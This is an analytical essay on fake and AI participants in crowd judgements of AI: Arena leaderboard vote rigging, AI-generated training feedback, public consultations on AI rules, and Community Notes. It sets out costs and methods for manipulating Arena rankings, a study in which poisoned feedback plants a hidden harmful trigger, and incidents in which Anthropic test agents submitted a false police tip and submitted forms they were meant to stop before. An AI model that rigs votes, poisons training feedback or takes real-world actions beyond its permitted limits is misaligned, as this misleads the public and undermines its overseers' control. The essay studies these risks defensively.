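A deposit makes fakes expensive without requiring proof of personhood. Suppose respondents deposit $20 and lose it if they fail a set of checks that catches half of all AI agents. An attacker would need about 32 agents to get 16 through, and would lose about $320. But at the 2.4% false-alarm rate of Zhang and colleagues' best tests, an honest respondent would lose 48 cents on average, about a third of a typical $1.50 reward. Few people would risk $20 to earn $1.50, and some could not afford to. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that paid accounts burden poorer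 users and don't stop the most profitable abuse.

Sites can instead give more weight to people who have built up a good record. This delays an attacker, but the attacker can build records for a thousand accounts at the same time and can even profit from doing so. At five cents a survey, an agent that completes one survey a week for two years costs about $5.20 to run and earns $156 in rewards if nobody catches it. Requiring a long record also shuts out honest newcomers.

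Members of a verified panel such as Verasight's give up their anonymity to the company, so it can contact them again. Suppose 16 of the 1,600 respondents to a poll have rented out their places on the panel, and the company telephones 100 respondents at random to ask about their answers. The company would then have about a 64% chance of reaching at least one of the 16. An honest respondent might also have forgotten the survey, so the company would need more than one suspicious call before it discarded the poll.

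## Crowd judgements used to rank, train and govern AI

Developers and governments also use crowds to judge AI. Visitors to public websites vote on which chatbot gives the better answer, paid workers rate the answers used to train models, and members of the public help decide what the models should be allowed to do. A fake participant can distort these judgements, and the companies being judged have the means, and sometimes a motive, to supply one.

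### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public ranking of language models started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Visitors had made more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

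Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A program looks for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead about 51.6%.

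A vote can therefore affect the ranking of models that weren't in the comparison. Suppose A has beaten C in 60 of 100 votes, B has beaten C in 62 of 100, and A and B have never been compared. The formula puts A 70 points above C and B 85 points above C, so B ranks first. Four more votes for C over B cut B's lead over C to 68 points, which moves A into first place without any new votes on A.

### How many false votes move a model

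*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on the site's rankings using about 1.7 million past votes. With more than 190 models on the site, each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. An attacker who voted strategically only when the target model appeared raised it about four places on average with 20,000 new votes, while one who voted strategically in every comparison raised it about ten. Both attackers knew which models they were voting on. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where software had to guess the models' identities, the average gain was three to five places. The paper reports that a few hundred false votes can produce a smaller rise.

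In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many votes an attacker would need to change the rankings of particular models by voting only when the chosen model appeared. Their software recognised that model with more than 95% accuracy.

| Move | False votes | Prompts submitted | Cost at $2.20 a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
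| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | $39,600 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,200 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $52,800 |

The attacker needs about 60 prompts for every false vote because the chosen model rarely comes up. Without any defences, these prompts would cost almost nothing, and the main expense would be training the recognition software, at about $440. The last column shows the effect of one defence, ignoring prompts that somebody has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing the software for each new prompt would cost $2.20. That estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues found that their software also worked on prompts it had not been trained on.

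Limiting the number of prompts per account also raises the cost, because manipulating the ranking then takes more accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts each, moving a model from fifth to fourth would take 180 accounts. Requiring a login linked to a phone number or an existing social media profile makes each account more expensive.

Defences that look for suspicious votes had mixed results. Min and colleagues found that suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. Comparing each user's votes with the normal pattern also caught crude attackers, but attackers who adapted were much harder to catch. Huang and colleagues could detect more of them by adding random errors to the published ratings, but this makes the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

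Another option is to discard votes that contradict a model's record. Even with the strictest version that Min and colleagues tested, the attacker still gained six or seven places. If a weaker model wins 25% of honest comparisons with a stronger one, this filter would also throw out every new vote for the weaker model and make it appear to lose every time.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that the problem remains in any ranking that uses this formula and lets anybody vote. In a set of 100,000 votes on 55 models, fewer than 2,000 false votes were enough to raise a model by two or three places. The live site has far more votes, so an established model should be harder to move there. Some of their methods need no false votes. For example, someone promoting a model that is unusually good at Amharic can write every prompt in Amharic and vote honestly. Entering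 ten copies of a carefully chosen rival raised a model by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven.

All these attacks were simulations. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the real ranking. An anonymous forum user claims to have manipulated it and profited from bets on the result, but this is unverified. There is a financial motive to try, because Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out according to Arena's ranking. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes. A script could cast that many without any invented personas, although a language model would make it easier to write thousands of different prompts.

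### Advantages that need no fake voters

The best-documented distortion of Arena's ranking came from developers, not voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had models on the site.

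A developer who enters several models and keeps only the best score benefits partly from luck. A rating based on 1,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer entered 27 identical models and kept the highest score, that score would on average be about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. That is correct, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have benefited, even if the difference was due to chance.

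The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. In one place, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points from ten versions, and in another at about 50 points from twenty. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the versions were assumed to differ. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, where the calculation above would give about 14. It adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

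New votes remove the luck, but they don't remove the benefit of choosing the version that Arena's visitors like best. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "customized" to appeal to human voters. Even if every vote came from a real person with an honest opinion, the votes could still have misled anyone who expected the released model to behave like the one tested.

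Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, had a public policy of letting developers test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions, so smaller developers may not have known they could.

Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena notes that a language model judged this test, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

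Under its current rules, set out in April, Arena (2026) marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena removes a model if the public version differs from the one tested under its early-release scheme, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Developers can still test several versions and withdraw the ones that do badly, which Singh and colleagues wanted to stop. The 2026 policy doesn't explain how Arena screens out fake votes. In 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking, which outsiders need to look for signs of manipulation, but the 2026 version mentions only "portions" of its data.

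### Paid feedback that comes from a model

A false vote on Arena changes a published score, while one used in training can change the model. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, then use the choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models commonly use the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena.

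Some of these choices may come from a chatbot. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystrokes and a detector trained for the task, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is based on fewer than 50 summaries, and long writing tasks are especially tempting to hand to a chatbot. In a larger follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one. That share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

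Neither study measured how often people use AI when they only have to click on one of two answers. The chat histories Sehgal and colleagues studied suggest that AI use is much rarer in ordinary research studies but isn't limited to written answers. There is no reliable public figure for the share of commercial training feedback that comes from models.

Even a moderate share of chatbot-made choices could reverse what a reward model learns. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, while the chatbot that some workers consult picks it only 20% of the time. If 30% of the choices come from the chatbot, the shorter answer wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the recorded comparisons. The reward model will learn that people slightly prefer the longer answer.

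The usual quality checks may miss this. Companies often include comparisons with a known right answer, which a chatbot would probably get right, and measure how often workers agree. Workers who all consult the same chatbot will agree more often, so a company that dismisses people who disagree with the majority could dismiss those who gave their own opinions.

Labels from a language model aren't necessarily worse than labels from people. Researchers at Google found in 2023 that people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback over those from a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. Anthropic has openly used AI feedback since 2022 in a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using written principles. A developer who knows that a model produced the labels can check a sample of them against people's choices.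 But if the labels are wrongly marked as human, the developer pays for independent opinions and gets a model's judgements, which may already be similar to those of the model being trained. Using those labels to test how well the trained model matches people's judgements would overstate the match.

Attackers can also manipulate the feedback used to train a model. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that mislabelling about 5% of it could create a hidden trigger that made the model produce harmful answers. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to provide feedback for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so two of them would have supplied 5% if all had done equal amounts of work. A small workforce is easier to interview and supervise than an anonymous crowd, but each dishonest member has far more influence.

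### Asking the public to help write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. A survey company recruited the participants to match the population in age, sex, income and region. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and used it to train an experimental model. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable.

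The Collective Constitutional AI project relied on the recruiter to make sure that the participants were separate people. The number of fake participants is unknown, but recent audits of survey platforms suggest that there may have been some.

The effect of a few fakes would have depended on how Polis grouped them. To find statements with broad support, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees, using the formula (1 + number who agree)/(2 + number who vote), and multiplies these shares together. If 90% of the people in each of two groups of 500 agree with a statement, it scores about 0.81. If 50 fakes then vote against it and Polis treats them as a third group, their estimated share is 1/52, or about 0.02. The statement's score falls to about 0.016, although 86% of the 1,050 participants agree with it.

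This method prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, which is usually good when writing rules for everyone. But it also gives a small set of fake participants something close to a veto. Organisers could guard against this by checking any small group whose members vote almost identically before counting it as a separate part of the public.

In 2023, OpenAI began by awarding ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public influence AI. For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. It then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, and looked at where the rankings differed. OpenAI changed parts of the document as a result but rejected or postponed other suggestions.

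It also published the rankings with the participants' explanations and demographic details. Outsiders can search these for duplicates or text that looks AI-written, but they can't confirm who the participants were. Both projects left the final decision with the company, so an outsider who invented participants might still have failed to influence the rules.

Governments that consult the public about AI usually let anybody respond. Britain received more than 11,500 responses to its 2024–25 consultation on AI and copyright. Among those who used the online form, 88% wanted to require AI companies to get a licence in all cases, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. The American government received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. As in the vaping consultation, these figures cover only the people who chose to respond.

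Opinion polls about AI vary in how exposed they are to fakes. In June 2025, 50% of 5,023 Americans from Pew's randomly recruited panel said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development, based on a YouGov poll of 1,001 people from an opt-in panel. Question wording may affect the results of either poll more than fakes do, but fakes are especially likely to skew results on this subject, since the respondents who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests were also more tolerant of AI use.

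### When the judged can supply the judges

An AI developer already has software that could cast fake votes, whereas a shopkeeper who buys fake reviews has to find people or software to write them. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer could also recognise its own model's answers on Arena more easily than anyone else, because it can keep a record of everything the model writes. This is evidence that developers have an opportunity to cast false votes, not that any of them has done so.

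Arena has a conflict of interest too, because it earns money from companies whose products it ranks. According to Constantin, its revenue had reached $100 million a year by June 2026 and came from selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October. Arena also introduced a ranking of how well models behave, including whether they do things the user didn't ask for or falsely claim to have finished a task. A company might care even more about its position on that ranking if regulators or customers started to rely on it. The payments don't show that Arena favours the companies, but they are a good reason to let outsiders check the votes.

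Bias can also arise without anyone trying to cheat. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models could often recognise their own summaries and tended to rate them above others that people considered equally good. If 10% of voters let a chatbot choose for them, and it picks its own answer 70% of the time over an equally good rival, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 52%. That would add about 14 points to its rating, slightly more than LMArena's estimate of the advantage from private testing.

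An AI agent can become a fake participant by accident. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It had no such information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. The police had marked the tip as spam. On 7 October, 81 days after the tip, Anthropic told them what had happened, according to CBS News (2026).

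There is no sign that anybody wanted to mislead the police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website when it was supposed to stop before submitting them. Both incidents look like failures to keep a test away from real websites, and neither shows that a model tried to influence a public decision.

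But the police could not have told from the form alone whether a tip came from a malicious person, a deliberate campaign or a badly contained test. If the randomly chosen page had been a consultation on AI regulation, the agency might have received a comment from an Anthropic model about rules that would affect Anthropic, which could have looked like astroturfing even if the cause was still a badly contained test. A deliberate campaign would probably produce many comments on one side, while a random test might leave one comment on each of many unrelated sites. With a single submission, however, an agency would need the developer's records of what the model had been told to do to tell which it was. It would have to know which developer to ask, or depend on the developer to come forward, as Anthropic eventually did.

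Accidents would be easier to sort out if agents identified themselves when submitting a form. A dishonest operator could remove the label, so agencies would still need other checks. Developers can also prevent these accidents by running tests on copies of websites.

### The case for letting AI help

Keeping AI out altogether would mean losing help from systems that are open about being AI. In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, contributors write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed a compromise in which AI could write notes too, but only people would rate them. X has since allowed AI writers to take part.

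*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared an AI writer with human ones on X.

| Result | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| No verdict | 85.81% | 77.85% |
| Median time to be rated helpful | 7.38 hours | 5.90 hours |

Human notes were more likely than the AI's to be rated helpful, but also more likely to be rated unhelpful. Among the notes that got a verdict, 92% of the AI's were rated helpful, compared with 81% of the human ones. X's rules put the AI at a disadvantage by making it submit notes later, when fewer people were likely to rate them. But the notes without a verdict may have been worse than the rest, so 92% could exaggerate the AI's quality. The AI had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, even though human notes did better on average.

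AI writers also cover posts that people don't get to. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that they supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown on X, and that most of their successful notes were on posts where no person had proposed one. People still do well on subjects that move fast or need more nuance. The comparison between AI writers is limited because they didn't all choose from the same number of posts, but there is good evidence that raters find many of the notes useful.

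The arrangement works because writing a note doesn't count as a vote. If a company ran ten AI writers that all proposed the same correction, the correction would still need approval from human raters. Similarly, an AI system could usefully find factual mistakes in a consultation response or suggest a principle for a chatbot's constitution, as long as its contribution was labelled and people decided what to do with it.

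Fake raters would be much more dangerous than fake writers. Because X looks for agreement across political divides, an operator would have to build up accounts that seemed to belong to opposing sides. This is harder than creating a thousand accounts that all vote the same way, but Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to be able to do it. The ratings also help to train X's own AI writer, so a successful attack could affect the notes it writes later as well as those already on the site. If X wanted to require personhood credentials anywhere in the system, it would make sense to start with the raters.

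More AI notes also mean more work for the volunteer raters. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* describes software that saves their time by concentrating ratings on the notes most likely to succeed. This makes sense when there are too many notes to read, but it gives AI some influence over what people judge. X could test for mistakes by sending raters a random sample of the notes the software would have left out.
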